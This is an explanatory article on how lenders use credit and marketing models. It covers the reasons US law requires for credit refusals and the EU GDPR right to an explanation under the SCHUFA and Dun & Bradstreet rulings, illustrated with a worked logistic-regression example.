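# Explanation and audit requirements for machine-learning models in credit and marketing

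## How lenders and marketers use predictive models

A credit model uses what a lender knows about a person to estimate how likely that person is to stop repaying (default). The lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what price. Statisticians have worked on such models since 1941, when Durand studied instalment loans using a technique for separating two groups. Logistic regression had become the industry's standard method by the 1990s, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Marketing departments use related models to choose whom to approach.

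Errors in these models can deny someone a loan or a fair price, so legislators and bank supervisors have set rules for their use. Under explanation requirements, lenders must tell people why a decision went against them or how a score works. Under audit requirements, lenders must keep records, have the model independently checked and, in some places, test it for discrimination.

### From the mailing list to collections

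A hypothetical customer has two years of credit history, uses 90 percent of the limit on their cards, missed one payment in the past year and has recently applied for credit four times. Each application adds an inquiry to the customer's file at a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders and sells them.

Lenders use models to sort people before they apply for credit. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US research nonprofit drafted in discussions with Citibank, JP Morgan Chase and other banks, lists the kinds of models lenders may use at each stage. A propensity model estimates who is likely to apply for a product, and a response model estimates who will answer a particular mailing. An eligibility model helps the lender exclude people it would probably refuse. An uplift model estimates how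 much the offer itself changes what a customer does. A US lender can also buy a list of people who meet its criteria from a credit bureau and send each of them a prescreened offer, which must be a firm offer of credit. People can keep receiving offers after a missed payment. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Facts Matter*, in which the trade group argues that card issuers compete hard, reports that US issuers mailed more than 400 million solicitations a month in 2023 and 2024, and that nearly 30 percent went to people with below-prime scores.

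When a customer responds to one of these offers, the lender pulls the credit file and may run separate models on it to detect fraud, estimate unverified income, and estimate the risk of default. The default model usually draws on payment history, the share of available credit in use, the age and mix of accounts, and recent applications. FinRegLab describes an illustrative policy, based on the US credit score scale of 300 to 850, in which the lender automatically approves applicants at 700 or above, rejects those below 600, and reviews the rest further.

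Human involvement in lending decisions varies. At workshops the European Central Bank held in 2025, 13 banks reported that their models support human decisions, except on small retail loans, which they sometimes automate. But the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) adds that in some cases the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to a customer who asks.

A lender that accepts a customer also has to decide what interest rate to charge. In FinRegLab's example, a borrower with a credit score of 760 might get a mortgage at 6 percent, while one with a score of 660 might pay 6.7 percent. Card rates are far higher. The US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), put the 2024 average at 25.2 percent for general-purpose cards and 31.3 percent for store-branded ones. Someone who carried the average balance of about $5,300 for a year at the lower rate would pay over $1,300 in interest.

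Once the account is open, the lender keeps scoring it, now using its own data on spending and payment dates, and raises or lowers the credit limit. *More Credit, More Debt*, a Federal Reserve note by Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), describes issuers' algorithms that continuously analyse spending and borrowing and often raise limits without a request from the cardholder. US rules place few restrictions on this practice, while Canada and the UK have begun to restrict it.

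If the customer starts to struggle, an early-delinquency model may flag the account before the first late payment, so the lender can send a reminder or offer hardship terms. Later, collections models estimate how much of the debt the lender is likely to recover and whether a payment plan or a settlement offer would work better.

### A small model and one applicant

The default model at the application stage can be very simple. Here is an invented one with round numbers:

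log-odds of default = −4.5 + 0.02 × card utilisation in percent + 0.8 × missed payments in the last year + 0.15 × recent credit inquiries − 0.01 × months of credit history

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Lenders use them because they can run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so contributions from different inputs can simply add up, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For the customer above, the sum goes like this:

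| Input | Applicant's value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −4.50 |
| Card utilisation (percent) | 90 | 0.02 | +1.80 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.8 | +0.80 |
| Credit inquiries | 4 | 0.15 | +0.60 |
| Months of history | 24 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Total | | | −1.54 |

Raising *e* to the power −1.54 gives odds of 0.214, and dividing the odds by 1 plus the odds gives a probability of 17.7 percent. This lender refuses anyone above 10 percent (log-odds of about −2.20), so it turns the applicant down.

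A coefficient has a fixed effect on the log-odds but not on the probability. The missed payment adds 0.8 to every applicant's log-odds. It raises this applicant's estimated probability from 8.8 to 17.7 percent, but for someone with the same two-year history, no card balance and no inquiries, it raises the estimate from 0.9 to 1.9 percent.

### Scorecards, boosted trees and neural networks

The example is a logistic regression, and a scorecard is usually a logistic regression with its log-odds converted into points. Builders often choose the scale so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment. On that scale, the missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 23 points, and 90 percent utilisation lowers it by 52 compared with an unused card. Commercial scorecards usually also sort each input into bands and give each band a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the share of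 all repayers who fall in the band divided by the share of all defaulters who do. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes multiplying this value by a fitted coefficient to get the contribution to the score. A band's value does not depend on the rest of the applicant's record. Lenders who want it to can build separate scorecards for different groups of customers, but FinRegLab notes that most such systems have fewer than a dozen groups.

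Gradient-boosted trees find those dependencies automatically. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is utilisation above 80 percent? if so, has the customer missed a payment?), and each path through it ends in a number. Boosting builds trees one after another on data about past borrowers. After each tree, the procedure calculates every borrower's error by subtracting the predicted probability of default from the actual outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A past borrower with our applicant's predicted probability of 17.7 percent would have an error of 0.823 after defaulting or −0.177 after repaying. The next tree fits those errors, and the procedure adds a fraction of its output to the running total. This repeats for hundreds of trees, or thousands with the popular program XGBoost, and the final total is again a log-odds. In FinRegLab's example, such a model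 can count a recent late payment on a card the customer rarely uses for much less than one on a card in constant use. But utilisation now appears in many trees, at different thresholds and beside different questions, so there is no single coefficient to look up. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) gives this as the reason it is hard to gauge what one input contributes.

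A neural network processes its inputs in layers. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a nonlinear function, often one that squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and the last layer produces the probability of default. For the example, even a tiny network with four inputs and one hidden layer of ten units has 61 fitted numbers, compared with five in the logistic formula, and none of the 61 has a meaning a loan officer would recognise. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports from ECB workshops with 13 banks, a small sample, that European banks mostly use neural networks for fraud detection and tree-based models for credit scoring. Lenders outside banking have gone further. Affirm, a US company that offers instalment loans at shop checkouts, now uses a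 transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to score customers from the order and timing of events in their credit history (PYMNTS, *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See*, 2026).

Lenders commonly compare models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, fitted several models to 20,000 applications to one digital lender in Southern Europe. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, so the network correctly ranked about six more of every hundred pairs of a defaulter and a repayer.

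AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks applicants. If all the example model's probabilities were halved, its AUC would stay the same, but our applicant's probability would drop to 8.8 percent and the applicant would get the loan. A lender with a fixed cutoff therefore needs a model that produces accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

### Four properties that people run together

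Someone who asks for a "transparent" model may want a model they can read, an explanation of its output, publication of its code or data, or a way to check its decisions. A lender can provide any of these without providing the others.

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own formula or rules from inputs to output, as with the example model. If the lender keeps the formula secret, gives refused applicants no reasons, and deletes each applicant's data after deciding, the model is still interpretable, but only to the few employees allowed to see it, and nobody can later reconstruct a decision. A readable formula also doesn't show how its developers arrived at it. FinRegLab describes developers who keep two of four nearly identical measures of a customer's card limits, often without really understanding what distinct risk the two capture, and who seldom document what they left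 out.

After-the-fact explanations come from applying a separate method to a finished model. A well-known example is Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. A small bank might buy scores from a vendor and receive with each one the four inputs that lowered it most. If the vendor keeps no log and does not disclose the model's decision trees or training data, the bank cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful to the model. FinRegLab reports that vendors differ widely in what they will share, and that some withhold details on competitive and intellectual-property grounds.

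Openness means access to code or data. A company could publish a neural network with a million weights, and no reader could follow how it gets from a credit file to a probability. If the lender using the network does not record which version it ran, or on what inputs, an applicant with a complete copy of the model still could not establish what happened to their application.

Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct, test and check decisions using records and access to the model. A bank might keep a boosted-tree model secret and explain none of its decisions, yet store the inputs, model version and output for every application and let an examiner rerun them. The examiner can enter an applicant's stored inputs, confirm that the model returns the recorded output, and compare predicted with actual defaults across thousands of past loans, without inspecting the trees. This works best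 if the model does not change. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops lets a model keep learning after deployment, and Singh and colleagues give stability and auditability as the reason.

A score can be easy to calculate and still leave consumers without a specific explanation of why it changed. Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reported that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, introduced a score in March 2026 that consumers can calculate themselves. Consumers earn points on twelve criteria, and SCHUFA describes the total, between 100 and 999, as a simple sum. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collects cases from March to May in which people's ratings fell at the changeover although their finances had not changed. Some who asked why received only a general description of the procedure. One man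 with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts objected to his score of 695.

The federation chose striking cases and says they cannot show how common the problem is. The cases do show that a published formula leaves some questions unanswered. A consumer who recalculates the score learns how many points each criterion contributed, but not why moving house should count against anyone, or why the rating is lower than one the bureau had calculated by a different method.

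### Who asks for an account of the model

Credit applicants want to know what counted against them, whether the data were right and what they could change. "You are using 90 percent of your card limits" is more useful to them than a table of coefficients, especially if the figure is wrong, because they can spot the error. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to name the principal reasons, and European data-protection law gives people a right to intelligible information about how a score works.

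Within the lender, validators check and challenge the model. They are experienced staff who took no part in building it. They ask whether each relationship makes sense and holds on new data, and they could raise several objections to the example model. It treats the tenth inquiry the same as the first. It also assigns the lowest risk to people who never use their cards, whereas FinRegLab notes that risk may be lower at average utilisation than among people who almost never use credit. The estimate can also change because of other lenders' algorithms. If card issuers doubled the applicant's limits unasked and the balances stayed the same, utilisation would fall to 45 percent and the estimated probability of default to 8.0 percent. The lender would then approve the applicant, even though the applicant's debt had not changed.

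A supervisor, such as a banking regulator, cares less about any one applicant than about whether the institution understands and controls its models, including those it bought. FinRegLab stresses that US banks remain answerable to their examiners regardless of what a vendor discloses. The supervisor therefore wants validation reports, monitoring results and evidence that somebody acted on them. Most banks in the ECB workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but their answers are hard to compare because they had no common understanding of what explainability means. Some could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not describe the decision process.

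A court examines the model after a dispute has arisen over one decision or a pattern of them, and it needs evidence that the other side can contest. For our applicant, that would mean the four inputs as recorded on the day of the decision, the version of the formula then in force, and the rule that turned 17.7 percent into a refusal. A summary that the lender wrote afterwards is weak evidence of any of these. Lenders and credit bureaus often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrets. According to vzbv, EU data-protection law does not allow a company to rely on a blanket claim of that kind, and requires it to disclose the relevant information if the case is in dispute.

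## The specific reasons a US lender must give for refusing credit

The lender in the example refused an applicant whose estimated probability of default was 17.7 percent. In the United States, it must tell the applicant why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, has required this since Congress amended it in 1976. Regulation B, which the CFPB maintains, sets the details. The lender gives its reasons in an adverse action notice.

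Legislators wanted the reasons to be useful to the person refused. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Federal Reserve guide, quotes legislative history explaining that people would gain more from learning they were refused because of a short residence, a recent change of job or too much existing debt than from hearing only that they fell short of a lender's standards. Requiring lenders to name their reasons also makes it harder for them to hide discriminatory ones.

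### What the notice must contain

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses an application, closes an existing account or turns down a request for a higher limit. An enquiry can count as an application. Under the CFPB's commentary on the regulation, a lender that tells someone enquiring about a mortgage that it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy has refused an application and must give notice.

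The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it can give the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they may ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days from receiving the request to answer.

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the regulation, which says it is insufficient to state that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. So telling our applicant "your estimated risk was above our limit" would be insufficient, even though it is accurate.

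The CFPB's official commentary adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Our applicant could therefore receive a lawful notice that lists only "missed payments" and "card utilisation" and omits the 90 percent figure, the weight on it, and the cutoff.

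Many credit decisions depend on more than a score, and the lender must give reasons from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If a middling score sends the application to a loan officer, who then refuses it, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the officer's review.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons next to tick boxes, but lenders may not simply tick the nearest one. Under the instructions, which CustomsMobile reposts, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The main sample form has boxes for delinquent obligations, recent inquiries and limited credit experience, but none for card utilisation. For the example applicant, the nearest box is "excessive obligations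 in relation to income", which would be false because the model does not use income.

### The credit-reporting notice

The applicant's four inputs came from a credit bureau, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also applies. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a lender must give an FCRA notice when it bases adverse action even partly on a credit report, and in some cases when it relies on information from other third parties or an affiliated company.

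The lender must name the bureau that supplied the report, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and the right to dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance, listing up to four factors, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011), a rule that revised the model notices, put the disclosures required by both laws on one form, and many applicants do not notice that there are two.

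The key factors can differ from the principal reasons. Suppose the lender had also bought a bureau score of 610 for this applicant and used it. The key factors would describe the bureau's formula, which might give most weight to the missed payment. The principal reasons would have to describe the lender's own decision, which might have depended on data the bureau doesn't have, such as income. The commentary therefore does not let a lender substitute the key factors for the principal reasons.

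The two disclosures are most useful together. If the notice lists a missed payment and the applicant never missed one, they can use the FCRA disclosure to find out which credit bureau's file to check. They may qualify once the bureau removes the error.

### The same refusal with two different first reasons

Every input to a scoring system contributes something to the score, so the lender identifies the principal factors by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with a baseline. The commentary describes two acceptable baselines, the average among applicants who only just passed and the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons to give. In the example model, a higher number means more risk, so a shortfall appears as extra log-odds.

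In this example, applicants who narrowly passed have, on average, 80 percent utilisation, 0.5 missed payments, 3 inquiries and 20 months of history. Their log-odds are −2.25, a probability of about 9.5 percent, which is just under the cutoff. Applicants as a whole average 30 percent utilisation, 0.2 missed payments, 1 inquiry and 120 months of history.

| Input | Applicant | Just passed | Gap in log-odds | All applicants | Gap in log-odds |
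|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (percent) | 90 | 80 | 0.20 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Credit inquiries | 4 | 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Months of history | 24 | 20 | −0.04 | 120 | 0.96 |

Each gap is the coefficient times the difference between the two values. For utilisation compared with all applicants, that is 0.02 × 60 = 1.20. In a formula this simple, the same arithmetic also gives the Shapley values relative to the average applicant.

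With the first baseline, the notice would list missed payments, then utilisation, then inquiries. It would omit length of credit history, because the applicant's record is slightly longer than those of approved applicants. With the second baseline, the notice would list utilisation, then length of credit history, then missed payments. The applicant, the model and the decision are the same in both cases, and both notices are lawful.

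The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. This gives lenders considerable latitude, since the two named methods already produce different first reasons.

The just-passed baseline seems the better guide for a person who wants to be approved next time, because it compares them with people who were approved. We can test both lists by checking which single changes would have reversed the refusal. Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 8.8 percent, which is low enough to pass. Cutting utilisation from 90 to 57 percent would also have been enough. Removing all four inquiries would not have been enough, because the estimate would still have been 10.5 percent. The credit history would have had to be at least 90 months long, which would take the applicant another five and a half years. Yet the all-applicants baseline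 ranks the short history above the missed payment.

It also shows that high utilisation and a short record make this applicant riskier than the typical one, which someone comparing lenders may want to know. But the ranking depends on who else applies. If the lender ran a mailing campaign aimed at people new to credit, and the average history fell from 120 to 40 months, the applicant's gap on history would shrink from 0.96 to 0.16, and history would drop from the second reason to the last.

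### Many inputs, surprising inputs and inputs that act together

The commentary's methods date from a time when scorecards had perhaps a dozen factors. In January 2025 the CFPB published supervisory findings on credit card lenders whose models used more than a thousand inputs. Its examiners told lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick the reasons in their notices. These findings cover particular examinations and create no new legal requirement, but the example model can reproduce the underlying problem of picking accurate reasons.

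If the developers replaced the single utilisation input with five nearly identical ones, such as utilisation this month and last month, and gave each a fifth of the original weight, the score of an applicant with a steady 90 percent balance would not change. But the gap of 1.20 against all applicants would become five gaps of 0.24. History would become the first reason, missed payments the second and inquiries the third, with utilisation fourth and last on the list. With ten copies at 0.12 each, utilisation would still come fourth, but the listed input would describe only a tenth of the real effect, and a fourth unrelated input with a larger gap could push it off the notice. Lenders can avoid this by adding up related inputs before ranking them, but they then have to decide which inputs belong together, and that choice affects which reasons applicants are given.

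A model may rely on a factor that no applicant would expect. The commentary requires the lender to disclose the factor it actually used, even if the connection with creditworthiness may be obscure to the applicant, and gives the age of a car as an example. A lender that bases a refusal on shopping data must therefore say so. Under the CFPB's Circular 2023-03, which Compliance Alliance reposted, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably need to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history". The notice might have to name the type of business or goods.

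I expect many lenders to leave such inputs out, since few would want to put "purchases at discount stores" in a letter.

The reasons for a refusal are hardest to identify when inputs act together. In a boosted-tree model, for example, an otherwise ordinary applicant might have log-odds of default of −3.1. Four recent inquiries add 0.6. A missed payment and utilisation above 80 percent each add nothing alone, but together they add 1.0. An applicant with all three features has log-odds of −1.5, or an 18 percent probability of default, and the lender refuses credit.

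The ranking of reasons depends on how the lender measures each feature's effect. One method removes each feature in turn and records how far the log-odds fall, which gives 1.0 to the missed payment, 1.0 to utilisation and 0.6 to the inquiries. Another starts from the ordinary applicant and adds each feature on its own, which gives 0.6 to the inquiries and nothing to the others. A third splits the joint effect of the missed payment and utilisation evenly, giving 0.5 to each, so inquiries again come first. Yet without the inquiries this applicant would still be at 10.9 percent and still refused, whereas removing either the missed payment or the utilisation would lower the estimate to 7.6 percent and the applicant would pass. A lender that ranked inquiries first would therefore be giving as its main reason the only feature whose removal would not have changed the decision.

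The commentary's methods depend on each factor having its own score, so they don't show how to report a combination of factors. A notice could reasonably name the combination as one reason, for example "missed payment while card balances were close to their limits". This describes what the model scored more accurately than either factor alone would, and nothing in the commentary rules it out.

### What the CFPB withdrew and what still binds

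In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if it cannot accurately explain the model's decisions, and not understanding the model is no defence. After-the-fact explanations approximate the model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB applied the same reasoning to the sample forms and to unusual data.

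The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded the next day with an analysis titled *Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents*.

The loss of the circulars has a limited effect, because they were policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce the law and mostly applied existing text to new technology. The statute still requires specific reasons, and Regulation B still rules out "internal standards" and "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as answers. The commentary still requires lenders to describe the factors they actually scored, including obscure ones. It has more legal weight than the circulars had, because a lender that follows it in good faith has a defence in court. Applicants can also sue under ECOA, whatever the CFPB's priorities are. The CFPB's 2026 removal of disparate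 impact from Regulation B concerns discrimination claims, not the reasons lenders must give for refusing credit.

The CFPB no longer explicitly warns lenders that they must validate Shapley values or any other explanation method they use. Lenders now have to infer this from the word "accurately" in the commentary. I think the inference is sound, because a reason that misreports what the model did cannot accurately describe a scored factor. But no rule states how close an approximation must be or how a lender should measure it.

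### What Colorado adds from 2027

Colorado has gone further than federal law in some respects. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the 2024 act would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a statement of the principal reasons for a decision. The new act drops all three requirements and concentrates on disclosure.

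The act covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, that "materially influences" a decision in fields including lending. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The example model meets both conditions because the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. The act does not cover fraud prevention or marketing.

The lender must give notice before using such a model, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must send a plain-language description of the decision and the part the model played. It must also tell applicants about their rights and how to request more information, including the model's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data.

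Those rights are to have factual errors corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. Our applicant could dispute the missed payment but not the 17.7 percent, because the act excludes scores and predictions from correction. The reviewer needs training, the authority to overrule the model, and access to the principal factors behind its output, and may not simply accept that output. A lender with a black-box model therefore still has to work out the principal factors for its own staff, even though the act dropped the statement of principal reasons.

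Lenders must keep records that show compliance for at least three years after each decision. These records may include version identifiers and change logs. Regulation B itself sets a 25-month period for consumer applications.

A lender can send a single notice if it meets both the federal and Colorado requirements. An ordinary federal notice would probably fall short, because it does not mention the model's role or the right to human review. The Colorado act lets the lender fix this by adding a brief statement that a model materially influenced the decision and instructions for finding out more. Both deadlines are 30 days, but the federal one runs from the completed application and Colorado's runs from the decision, which comes later, so a federal notice that arrives on time also meets Colorado's deadline.

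The act left the details to the state attorney general, and the drafts changed during 2026. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed a first version on 11 August. According to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026), that draft brought back the requirement to give the principal reasons, with "real specificity", and did not allow a generic reference to internal standards or policies. These requirements closely resemble those in Regulation B.

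Businesses objected to several points in a revised draft from October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that lenders and others would have to name their data sources, down to individual data brokers, although the act mentions only "types, categories, and sources". On the Chamber's reading, requiring categories would be pointless if every source had to be named. The text could equally support the opposite reading, since the legislature listed sources separately from categories.

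Crenshaw's other objection is stronger. The October draft treated a final score as personal data that the company must hand over on request, and Crenshaw warned that outsiders could use scores to reconstruct a model. The example model has only five unknown numbers, so five applicants with sufficiently different records could solve for all of them by comparing their inputs and exact probabilities. A handful of scores would not be enough to reconstruct a model with hundreds of trees. Disclosing scores would therefore most expose the lenders with the simplest models.

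The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter piece on recruitment, quotes the adopted text, which presumes that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at it before or while deciding. A company can rebut this with evidence that the person reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to disagree. By the same logic, a loan officer who sees the 17.7 percent and then refuses has made a covered decision unless the lender can document an independent review. Crenshaw had complained that an earlier trigger, an output consistent with the outcome, would catch reviewers who reached the same answer on their own. The complaint is fair, but a lender can easily record what its officers looked at, and an outsider has no other way to tell a real review from a token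 one.

When an applicant asks for more information, the lender must provide it within 15 days. The lender must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and Staney reports that AI may not assist in the review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a review.

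California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply more narrowly. They apply only where the technology substantially replaces human judgement, and only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), while Colorado has no size threshold.

Enforcement in Colorado may be slow to start. Only the attorney general can bring a case, most companies get 60 days to fix a violation first, and the act gives applicants no new right to sue. As of early December 2026, the adopted rules were not yet final. A court has also barred enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

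## The right to know the logic behind a score in Europe

If the same lender refused the same applicant in the European Union, the applicant's main rights would come from data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Lenders and credit bureaus are both controllers.

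Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A controller may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

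Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a controller that makes automated decisions about a person must, on request, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. In practice, "logic" means the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to that person's data to reach the result.

A US lender must name the principal reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model decided, but need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The GDPR instead requires an account of how the system used the data, though the person usually has to ask for it. It doesn't require the lender to rank factors against a baseline, so our applicant would not receive two lawful notices with different first reasons. But if a loan officer really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the right to learn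 the logic becomes much less certain.

### When a score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau instead of calculating them. The bureau knows how the score works, but the lender makes the decision, so it was unclear which of them had to explain the score.

A lender refused a loan to a consumer, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and asked it to erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ sued the state. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked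 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023) is usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it automatically calculates the probability that someone will meet their payments, and a third party "draws strongly" on that probability to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

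The CJEU's main argument was that a narrower reading would leave the applicant with no one who both owed an explanation and could give one. The lender would have made the decision without knowing how the score was produced, and the bureau could say that it had made no decision. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, on the court's reading, the duties under Article 22 fall on the bureau as well as the lender.

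A score that a lender barely considers is not a decision, so the title of Verfassungsblog's commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) is broader than the court's holding. The court did not define how "strongly" a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. Under the illustrative policy in the first section, where a lender rejects everyone below 600 and reviews applicants between 600 and 700, the bureau has clearly made a decision about someone who scores 580. For someone who scores 650, it depends on what else the loan officer looks at. In the worked example, the bureau supplies only four facts and the lender calculates the 17.7 percent itself, so only the lender has to provide the explanation.

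Under the ruling, bureaus also need a legal basis for their scores. A bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores and rarely has their explicit consent, so it generally has to rely on a national law that authorises the practice. Section 31 of Germany's data-protection act covers scoring, but according to the law firm Noerr, the CJEU left the German courts to decide whether it meets the GDPR's conditions.

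### What the controller has to explain

In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind it. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected anything beyond the score it had given her and its explanation that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It lost in 2019.

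That ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the company would have to disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

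The Vienna court had reason to want a check, because the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but according to the assessment behind the refusal she could not afford €10 a month. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU suspended the proceedings until it had decided the SCHUFA case. The Vienna court then kept its request because that judgment had not answered its questions.

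The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It first compared the wording of the GDPR across languages. Some versions stress that the information should be useful or relevant and others that it should be important, while the English and German words can also mean that it should be easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest automated decisions. They cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons, so the GDPR gives them a genuine right to an explanation of the mechanism and of its result in their case.

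A controller can fail to explain a score adequately by disclosing too little, or by disclosing a lot in a form the person can't use. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A complex model does not excuse the controller, so a lender that uses a thousand decision trees owes the same kind of explanation as one that uses a short scorecard.

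The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, but left the national court to decide whether such an account is enough in a given case. This kind of account resembles a counterfactual explanation.

The court did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. People can check their own data through their right to a copy of it, which is separate from the right to learn the logic. The company had to explain the assessment behind the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the score it had sent to CK. By analogy, people whose SCHUFA ratings fell at the 2026 changeover might ask for an explanation of the difference if a lender had relied heavily on the new score.

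CK could not have discovered from the company's explanation alone that it described the wrong assessment. The judgment entitles people to an explanation they can understand, but only an authority or court with access to the system can confirm that the explanation is true.

### An explanation for the example applicant

Under this judgment, sending our applicant the five-number formula would probably not be enough. It is short, but few people could turn log-odds into a decision. A letter along these lines seems closer to what the court described:

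> Our automated system estimated a 17.7 percent chance that you would stop repaying this loan. We refuse every application above 10 percent, and no member of staff reviewed yours. The system used four facts from your credit file. You were using 90 percent of your card limits, had missed one payment in the past year, and had made four recent applications for credit, all of which raised the estimate. Your credit history was 24 months long, and a longer one would have lowered the estimate. With everything else unchanged, we would have approved you if you had not missed the payment, had been using 57 percent of your card limits or less, or had a credit history of at least 90 months. With no recent applications, the estimate would still have been 10.5 percent. We would also have approved you with 70 percent card use and two recent applications. If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us. You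 can also ask a member of staff to reconsider the decision, tell us about your circumstances, or contest the decision.

The lender can write this letter without disclosing any coefficients, and the letter is more useful than a US notice that lists only "missed payments" and "card utilisation". For a boosted-tree model, the lender would have to search for such changes by computer and might find many combinations that work. The judgment gives no guidance on which to report.

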